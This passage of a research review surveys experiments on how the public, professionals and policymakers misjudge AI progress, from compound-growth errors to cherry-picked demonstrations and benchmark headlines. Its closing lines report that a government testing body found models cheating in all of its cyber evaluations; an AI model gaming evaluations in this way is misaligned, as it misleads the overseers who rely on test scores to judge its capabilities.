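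AI time horizons have grown faster than any of these deposits, about sevenfold a year since 2023 by METR's estimate, against sixfold in the steepest condition. Study 3 can't show whether people misjudge AI even more badly, because nobody in it made a forecast about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", which is reasonable as a conjecture.

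Study 2 even counts somewhat against the idea. A person who treats 50% growth as 13% will expect every future level to take more than three times as long to arrive. If people estimated the date of human-level AI this way, they should have given very late dates, but their median was 2040. They probably don't start from a growth rate at all when asked about human-level AI.

To test whether the two errors are connected, researchers could ask the same people about deposits and about AI, and see whether those who are worst at calculating compound growth also forecast the slowest AI progress. A better test would show everyone the same rising series, labelled as AI capability for some and as a bank balance for others. Meikle ran neither test, and he pointed out that outside the experiment people can look up how fast computing improves and do the calculation.

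### Unwelcome conclusions

In Studies 4 to 6, Meikle asked whether people resist a conclusion about technology because they dislike it. Participants rated their agreement with predictions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Average agreement, unwelcome version | Average agreement, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: computers far surpass humans or chimpanzees | 802 | 4.29 (humans) | 4.54 (chimpanzees) |
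| 4: only people who chose growth of 50% or more | 318 | 4.31 (humans) | 4.89 (chimpanzees) |
| 5: technology has bad, neutral or good results | 639 | 3.66 (bad) | 4.16 (neutral), 4.15 (good) |
| 6: computers replace or help workers | 909 | 3.48 (replace) | 4.09 (help) |

In Study 4, participants first said how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and chose 50% growth learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Half of the participants saw the word "chimpanzees" instead of "humans" throughout.

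People agreed slightly less when computers overtook humans than when chimpanzees were overtaken. The difference was a quarter of a point and explained about 1% of the variation in the answers, though it was more than half a point among those who had chosen faster growth. Meikle attributed this to motivated reasoning, since people presumably mind being overtaken more than they mind chimpanzees being overtaken. But outdoing a chimpanzee is also easier, so someone who didn't mind either outcome might still find it more believable.

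"Reject" is too strong a word for these results. In Study 4, the average participant leaned towards agreeing that computers would surpass humans. Those who disagreed were not necessarily irrational. Someone who picks 50% from a menu in a few seconds and then learns that it implies a 600,000-fold lead has good reason to doubt the 50%.

Study 4 also comes closest to showing how fast people expect AI to improve. Three in five participants chose 1% or 25% a year, the two lowest rates offered. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so no rate was correct, but judging by these answers, most participants did not think computers were doubling in ability every year or two.

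In Study 5, people rated their agreement with four predictions, such as that by 2060 computers will be capable of most tasks humans can do today. One version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, another that it would create mass unemployment, and a third added nothing. The bad consequence lowered agreement by half a point, but the good one did not raise it. Someone who accepts the prediction about computers may still doubt that mass unemployment would follow, and we can't tell from the rating which part they disagreed with. Another prediction was that only self-driving cars would be on the road by 2040, which a participant could doubt without any wishful thinking.

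Study 6 tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. Participants read that computers would help with, or replace humans in, 50,000 US jobs by 2018, and that the number would then rise by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. They rated their agreement with a prediction that computers would do this in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. Agreement was 3.99 for the slowest growth, 3.76 for 10% and 3.63 for 50%.

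If dislike made people worse at accepting fast growth, the growth rate should have mattered more when computers replaced workers than when they helped them. Meikle found no such interaction (p = 0.28). He suggested the sample might have been too small, but 909 people would probably have been enough to detect a large interaction. The small effect of the growth rate is also hard to interpret, because people can reasonably find an event more likely by 4516 than by 2055. The year 2055 was also wrong, because with 50% growth from 50,000, computers would reach all 125 million jobs in 2038. Participants therefore never saw the real implication of the fastest rate.

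The differences in Studies 5 and 6 were modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. They show that wording a prediction as bad news makes people somewhat less likely to agree with it, not that most people deny bad news about AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of the United States, Germany and Italy in which 66% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected an increase. People may be more hopeful about themselves. Meikle cites a Gallup poll in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not their own.

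*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two experiments in which German citizens' attitudes to AI substantially biased how they interpreted evidence about its performance, in all three policy areas tested. This suggests that both enthusiasts and sceptics can misread a snapshot of current AI before they extrapolate from it.

### Telling people about timelines and automation

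Few experiments have given people information about AI's progress and then measured their forecasts. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that, according to experts, AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make the 2,440 participants more worried about losing jobs or more willing to support policies such as retraining. Those who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned than those who read none.

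Participants also estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), those who had read a forecast gave somewhat earlier dates, but moving the experts' date by 34 years made little difference to when they expected job losses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more believable. However, Menon and Zhang gave participants the experts' date without the data behind it, and someone who distrusts the experts can easily dismiss a date.

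Specific figures about familiar jobs had a larger effect. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated the share of core tasks in four occupations that computers could already do. Some then saw their answers next to estimates from a German government research institute, and everyone answered again.

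| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Advisers who started lower | Average rise after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Advisers who saw no estimates hardly changed their answers. Those who saw them changed their answers least for their own occupation, which fits motivated reasoning, but they also know that job best and had more reason to trust their own judgment. The institute's estimates are debatable because they give every core task equal weight and count anything a computer could do in principle, so a tax clerk scores 100% largely because of ordinary accounting software. The experiment shows that people in a profession will revise their view of present automation when they see figures for it,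 but not that they will expect faster progress. The advisers did not change their hiring plans.

Direct experience of AI may not make it seem more threatening. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Using it made them more positive about the technology but no more likely to see it as a risk to themselves. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, described by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but support for a policy doesn't show how quickly someone expects AI to improve.

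No published experiment appears to have shown lay people a chart of AI capabilities over time and compared their forecasts with those of people who saw none. LEAP comes close because its participants usually see a past figure before they forecast, but they all see it, so there is no comparison group. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered trial led by Jeffrey Fossett of Johns Hopkins University, may help. It concerns beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, and is scheduled to end in September 2026. The public entry omits the design so that participants can't learn of it, and it lists no results.

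## How do people judge a whole system from the few results they have seen?

Every forecast of AI progress starts from a belief about what AI can do now, and people form that belief from a few cases. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem and expects it to handle chemistry too has already extrapolated from one task to another before thinking about the future. Most experiments on this kind of inference used real AI systems, so their findings apply more directly to AI than those from experiments on savings or sales, though many of the systems are now several years old.

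### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people infer from a model's answer to one question how it will do on others. They measured it with a survey in which each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered the other and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model, so participants could not rely on its reputation.

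The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects such as law, literature and arithmetic. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and weighted the survey towards those pairs. They collected 18,972 judgments in all.

Mistakes affected people more than successes did. When the researchers applied the trained BERT to 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a correct one. A correct answer to an easy question about colours barely raised people's confidence in a model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered it.

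Inferences like these can make a stronger model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A person who tries the weaker model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. A person who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable calculus problem may give it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it is at least as good as the weaker model on every question.

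To check whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight language models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. For each question, the score depends on the belief (the estimated chance of a correct answer) and on what the model did:

score = belief, if the model answers correctly
score = α × (1 − belief), if the model answers wrongly

They then rescaled the average so that perfect foresight scores 1. The weight α reflects how harmful mistakes are. Setting α = 1 describes someone who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it, and α = 99 describes someone who has to be at least 99% sure.

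| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best in the first two columns and worst in the last. The last column gives nearly all the weight to questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubted, on average, that the model would answer those questions correctly. GPT-4 is more often right on the question people see, which leads them to expect more of it on all the others, including the ones it then fails.

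The reversal is very small, though. On questions the models got wrong, the predicted belief that they would answer correctly was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca. The first column is more informative. Always saying 50% would score 0.5, so seeing one answer told people hardly anything about how even GPT-4 would do on the next question.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

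If a child solves an algebra problem, we can assume that the child can add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. In their model, a person judges how hard a task is for AI by mixing in how hard it is for humans:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. The person also assumes that a single underlying ability determines success on every task. These two assumptions make failure on an easy task and success on a hard one especially informative. For example, suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak AI solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones.

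| What the person sees | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% |

This is sound reasoning about students, and the statistical models behind school tests rely on it. It goes wrong if the problems that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for AI.

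Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans. Other participants were paid for accuracy to predict the results, 911 of them for ChatGPT and 222 for a randomly chosen human.

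| Success rate | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a human | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual, ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

People expected too much of ChatGPT on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones. Their predictions closely resembled those of the most optimistic tenth of the group that made predictions about humans, as if they thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths.

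Seeing a single result changed the predictions as the model implies. According to the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both differences should have been zero, because ChatGPT's success rate did not depend on how hard a problem was for people.

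The error persisted with more experience. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 practice decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to AI, and saw the result each time. AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 73% and 15% when the researchers presented the AI as a black box.

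Dreyfuss and Raux also worked with a parenting website whose chatbot gave mostly very useful answers but sometimes misunderstood questions. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to fit the seat and an answer about baby food are equally useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers of either the more human kind or the stranger kind. Of those who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

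In a theoretical extension, Dreyfuss and Raux let the technology improve over time. In this model, people who project human difficulty onto AI adopt it too late and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. Forecasts might follow a similar pattern. People might dismiss AI for years because of its silly mistakes, then overrate it after one spectacular success, but no one has tested this.

### Does this hold for newer models?

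AI still fails at some things that people find easy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants exert effort. The models scored 100% on addition, which economists regard as demanding, but did poorly at counting zeros, which takes people little thought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models often struggle to count objects in a scene, and irrelevant details in a maths problem can make them much less accurate.

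Human difficulty can still be a useful guide. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately for those that human experts had rated as easier. METR's time horizon depends on a similar link, since AI systems generally succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Dreyfuss and Raux's flat line for one 2023 model on school mathematics is therefore a special case, and projecting human difficulty onto AI is a bigger mistake in some fields than in others.

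A recent experiment also casts doubt on how much strange mistakes put people off. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

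| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

Only the number of errors clearly mattered. The difference between easy and hard errors was too small to distinguish from chance, although easy errors lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is in general. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with odd weaknesses as long as they can see the pattern, as they do with calculators. The pattern was easy to see in this study because all the errors fell at one end of the scale, whereas people using an ordinary chatbot have to work it out from scattered cases.

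The bids also show how little people changed their minds. For someone who is neutral about risk, a bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. The error rate was 40 points higher in the second group, but confidence was only 12 points lower. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

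### When one success suggests general ability

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the fallacy of composition, in which people infer broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task. A model that detects pneumonia on chest scans, for example, may fail on rarer diseases or on scans from a different group of patients. People seem prone to this with AI because they think of it as having one general ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

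The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same point in a 2017 essay about predictions of AI. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume they know what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one. Brooks pointed out that the software of the time could label the photo but could not answer such questions. Current models that process both images and text can now label the photo and answer the questions.

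The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term first-step fallacy for the belief that any success, however small, is a step along a continuous path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Experts have committed the fallacy too. In 1965, after programs had proved theorems and learned to play draughts, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but in 1985 they were still far from it.

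Since then, the record has been mixed. Driverless cars are spreading far more slowly than Stuart Russell expected. But someone who saw ChatGPT pass school maths tests in 2023 and concluded that AI would soon do research mathematics would have been right, even though the tests were poor evidence for it. Spotting the fallacy in someone's argument therefore doesn't prove their forecast wrong. To judge the forecast, we would need to know what the predicted task requires beyond the one AI has already done, and how quickly AI has been improving at those things.

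### When a mistake looks like a permanent limit

A correct observation about AI's weaknesses can quickly go out of date. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost a game to a chess program.

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, described the modern form of this error in a September 2025 essay. People notice that AI can write programs but often makes mistakes, and they jump to the conclusion that it will never program at a human level. Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that AI would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, already past that mark, at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the longest measured time horizon was still only about 3 hours in May, so people were right that AI often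 made mistakes on long tasks and were wrong only if they expected the mistakes to last.

A mistake can also have a narrower cause than it seems to. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT could pass a business school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". In a person, this miscount would suggest serious trouble with reading. But a language model receives text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so it has no direct access to the spelling. Newer models that reason step by step usually count the letters correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test because a question is confusingly worded, and a model may fail because of how it receives text or the format it has to answer in. A single success or failure therefore doesn't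 prove whether a system has a capacity.

Some weaknesses last for years. Models were already known for inventing citations in 2023, and according to the *International AI Safety Report*, they were still doing so in 2026. Mistakes in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, have tended to disappear faster than mistakes in work that only a person can judge.

Assuming that a system's mistake is permanent distorts a forecast more than underestimating growth does. People who underestimate growth, which is called trend damping, predict a date that is too late, while people who assume a permanent limit predict that the capability will never arrive, as with the "never" answers in Meikle's survey.

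### Judging AI by an old model

People may also be judging from a system that is no longer the best available. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, distinguished two groups of people. One group has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes. The other uses the latest paid models for professional programming, mathematics or research, and has watched them reorganise an entire code base in an hour. Both groups accurately describe what they have seen, but they talk past each other because they have used different systems.

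People can easily take ChatGPT's voice mode for the most advanced version, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o era, with knowledge that ended in April 2024 (Willison 2026). At the pace METR has measured since 2023, someone who judges AI by a two-year-old model underestimates the length of software tasks that current AI can complete by a factor of nearly 50.

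Many people did not use the better models even when they were paying for them. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in August 2025, soon after ChatGPT started choosing a model for its users automatically. Before that change, almost a year after the first reasoning model came out, only 7% of paying "Plus" users and under 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. After it, the shares rose to 24% and 7%. Before the change, most users therefore saw the slower of Epoch AI's two trends, the one for non-reasoning models.

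Few people pay for AI. According to YouGov, 81% of American AI users have free or basic versions, 8% have their own premium subscription and 12% have access through an employer. CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* reports that 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. Companies sometimes give free users limited access to their newest models, but people on free plans probably see less of the long, expensive work in which AI has recently improved most. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that people whose employers pay for a subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans.

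Trying a better model may not be enough to correct an old impression. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks, such as writing a message to a recruiter, with one of six models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each participant first read a description of the model. A third read an accurate description, a third read that the model was stronger than it was, and a third read that it was weaker.

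Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using it narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model used, not on how it was described, yet that quality did not predict how people's ratings changed. Ratings rose when the model exceeded expectations and when people felt more confident working with it. The effect was no smaller among people who used chatbots often. The sessions were short and the tasks mostly creative, so Morabito and colleagues can't say whether months of use would close the gap. After an hour with a new model, though, a sceptic may still rate it lower than its results justify.

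### What Americans think AI can already do

The largest survey on the subject is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) asked how well AI could perform each of 14 workplace tasks today. The share of people who rated AI as good as humans or better ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research.

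These are high ratings for a public that expects slow progress. This fits Sacher and colleagues' finding that the public and Anthropic's staff judge AI's present abilities similarly but disagree about the future. We can't say whether the ratings are accurate, because nobody has scored AI on the same 14 tasks. "Research" could mean looking up a holiday destination or running a laboratory, and someone thinking only of holidays may give AI a high rating without considering it especially capable. The low rating for service and support may partly reflect years of frustration with automated phone lines and website chatbots, most of which were much weaker than current models.

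People who thought AI was better at a task were also more willing to involve it in their own work. But even for research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement. A person's refusal to use AI is therefore poor evidence that they think it can't do the task.

Anthropic compared users' and non-users' worries about AI, but did not publish a similar comparison of their capability ratings. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worry that it will take jobs, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. Users may worry less because using AI has shown them its limits, because they have learned to work with it, or because they were less worried before they started. Only the first explanation would mean that users have a lower opinion of what AI can do.

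People who follow AI less closely may draw different conclusions from the same mistakes. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, while those who followed AI more closely did not. After the easy errors, the first group also bid about 9 cents less than everyone else. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a viral clip of a chatbot failing at something simple will be most misleading to people who see little else of AI.

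## How do policymakers form expectations from demonstrations and benchmark news?

Policymakers learn what AI can do from chatbots they use, demonstrations, hearings, company briefings and headlines about test scores. Researchers have tested which messages catch legislators' attention and whether politicians share ordinary biases, but no published study appears to have asked officials for a forecast before and after they saw a particular demonstration or score. We therefore have to infer how such snapshots shape officials' expectations from experiments on other subjects, a few surveys and what officials said after well-known releases.

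### Stories, fact sheets and clicks

The largest experiment on policymakers and AI measured their interest rather than their expectations. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar.

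The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The paper treats the two as equally effective, and emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economic competition. These percentages are relative, so if a hypothetical 6% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the share to about 8%.

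Legislators responded more in legislatures with more staff and time, and in states with less experience of AI policy. But clicks don't show what legislators concluded. A legislator who reads about Williams might decide that AI is too unreliable to matter much, or that it is spreading dangerously fast. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators could compare a story with their own experience of a chatbot.

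### Politicians and civil servants share ordinary biases

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that they were at least as prone to common reasoning errors as other people. They were more inclined than others to persist with a course of action because they had already invested in it, and to prefer whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The wording of a risk also strongly affected their choices.

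PoliSciData's *Dutch Politicians' Judgment* summarises an experiment with 211 local politicians and 260 students in the Netherlands. The experiment tested for scope neglect, which is paying too little attention to quantities, and for the conjunction error, which is judging a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. Both errors occurred, but not in every scenario. The conjunction error could easily affect views of AI. A cyberattack by criminals using a stolen AI model can't be more likely than a cyberattack by criminals, but the more detailed scenario may seem more plausible.

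The most detailed evidence comes from civil servants. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. In one task, staff read a small table and said which of two conclusions it supported. They all saw the same figures, but some were told that these came from a skin cream trial and others that they came from a minimum wage study. The researchers had chosen the figures to mislead anyone who looked at only part of the table.

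In an invented example of such a table, 200 patients who used the cream got better and 70 got worse. Among those who didn't use it, 100 got better and 20 got worse. Only 74% of the cream's users improved, compared with 83% of the others, but the cream seems to help because 200 is more than 100.

When the figures were about a skin cream, 65% of staff chose the right conclusion. When they were about the minimum wage, 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Staff were also less accurate when the figures contradicted their views on inequality. Those with the most extreme views were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to read unwelcome figures correctly than those with neutral views. In the German experiments, citizens' attitudes to AI similarly biased their reading of evidence about its performance.

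In another task, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% chose the gamble when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but 65% did when they described them as deaths.

Discussion helped with only one of these problems. In a smaller experiment, 81 of the department's economists did both tasks alone, and 78 then repeated them in pairs. Accuracy with the table rose by 12%, though practice may explain some of that. The wording of gains and losses affected them as much as before. If this carries over to AI, a colleague could help an official read a table of scores correctly, but might be just as susceptible to how a company or campaigner describes them. None of these experiments involved AI or asked anyone to continue a trend, so we don't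 know whether politicians underestimate exponential growth as much as other people do.

### What officials expect

The survey closest to a forecast by officials covers US national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom were serving or had served in government. Their median best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. For AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, the median was 2038, though twenty said it would never arrive.

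The researchers recruited these respondents through professional networks, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. People who consider AI important were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

In their written answers, almost all the respondents agreed that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate the pace of AI progress. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought that officials overestimate AI in some areas and underestimate it in others, or that they expect too much of current systems and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. As the surveys of human-level AI have already shown, the same person can overestimate and underestimate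 AI at once.

No comparable survey of legislators seems to exist. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 US state legislators, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, about their knowledge of AI and their views on regulation. About 2% of those invited took part. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% of the British members of Parliament (MPs) polled felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Neither result measures how quickly legislators expect AI to improve.

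Public statements give a rough idea of which policymakers talk about future AI capabilities. *What Washington says about AGI* used one AI model to look up every member of Congress and another to score their statements. About 20 of the 535 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes on AI for 151. The author warns that the scores are noisy, and a member who has said nothing may still have a view. Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. One of them, the physicist Bill Foster, used neural networks in the 1990s and has spoken of exponential growth in AI capabilities.

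Ministers often cite other people's dates for future AI capabilities. On 3 February 2026, Lord Leong, speaking for the British government, told the House of Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, but added that there was considerable debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such an answer lets a minister acknowledge a forecast without committing the government to it.

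### Where policymakers see AI

Many policymakers probably see what current AI can do most often by using a chatbot themselves. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day (69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats), mostly for research, writing and brainstorming. The share who said AI informed their perspective on a topic rose from 17% to 27% in a year. Someone who uses AI to draft memos learns how well it writes, but not how well it carries out a two-day programming project.

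At hearings, legislators hear from experts, executives and campaigners. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House committee hearing on competition with China where several members discussed AGI with an understanding that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Raja Krishnamoorthi, for example, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. Hearings can show that members have learned the vocabulary, but their questions seldom include a date or a probability.

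Legislators can watch AI systems at work in private demonstrations. CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates the dangers of AI, has presented to a group of state lawmakers working on regulation and to staff of the US standards agency. One presentation can also reach many officials who never met its makers. For example, Arizona's chief election security official later gave CivAI's demonstration to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

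Campaigners and companies also brief policymakers in person. Respondents to the IST survey worried that a government without its own technical experts has to rely on what AI companies tell it. Companies have reason to show AI at its best and campaigners to show it at its most alarming, so both may make it seem more capable than an official would find it in daily use. A sceptic can give the opposite impression by selecting a few failures.

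Government testing bodies are meant to offer a more independent view. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years. Most of the ministers and officials who read a summary of its results lack the testers' expertise.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do something at least once. It doesn't show how many attempts the presenter made. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

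1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. The table shows this for ten attempts, along with the chance of at least one failure.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | At least one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | almost certain |
| 10% | 65% | almost certain |
| 30% | 97% | almost certain |
| 80% | almost certain | 89% |

An audience that sees only one recording can't tell a system that fails 70% of the time from one that works 80% of the time. A presenter can nearly always record a success with the first, and a critic can nearly always record a failure with the second.

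An official who watches a successful cyberattack demonstration also can't tell whether it cost ten dollars or ten thousand, and so can't judge how many criminals could afford it. In its cyber tests in spring 2026, AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt, and their results kept improving up to that limit.

The result of a demonstration also depends on its conditions, since a presenter may have given the system a password, a simplified problem or hours of help in advance. The audience doesn't see what the previous model would have done with the same task, so the demonstration shows them how capable AI is but not how fast it is improving. Many officials will probably judge the pace by how surprised they are. The experiments on single answers suggest that they may also infer from one success or failure how a system will do at quite different tasks.

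### What a benchmark headline leaves out

A benchmark score at least comes from a fixed set of tasks, but headlines seldom have room for earlier scores. "AI solves 40% of hard problems" could describe a rise from 2% in a year or no change at all, so a reader who remembers no previous figure has no trend to extrapolate from.

Even when a test compares two models, journalists can choose which result to report. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on finding unknown flaws in real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite". A journalist could accurately report either that the score had more than quadrupled or that AI still couldn't solve any of the most difficult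 challenges.

The choice of test also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and also describes contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. An official who reads that scores have stopped rising, or have suddenly jumped, needs to know whether the benchmark is saturated, which hides progress, or contaminated, which exaggerates it.

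Testers also have to decide how much computing power a model may use. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising this limit changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A score can therefore be too low because the tester stopped the model early. Scores can also be too high because models cheat, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

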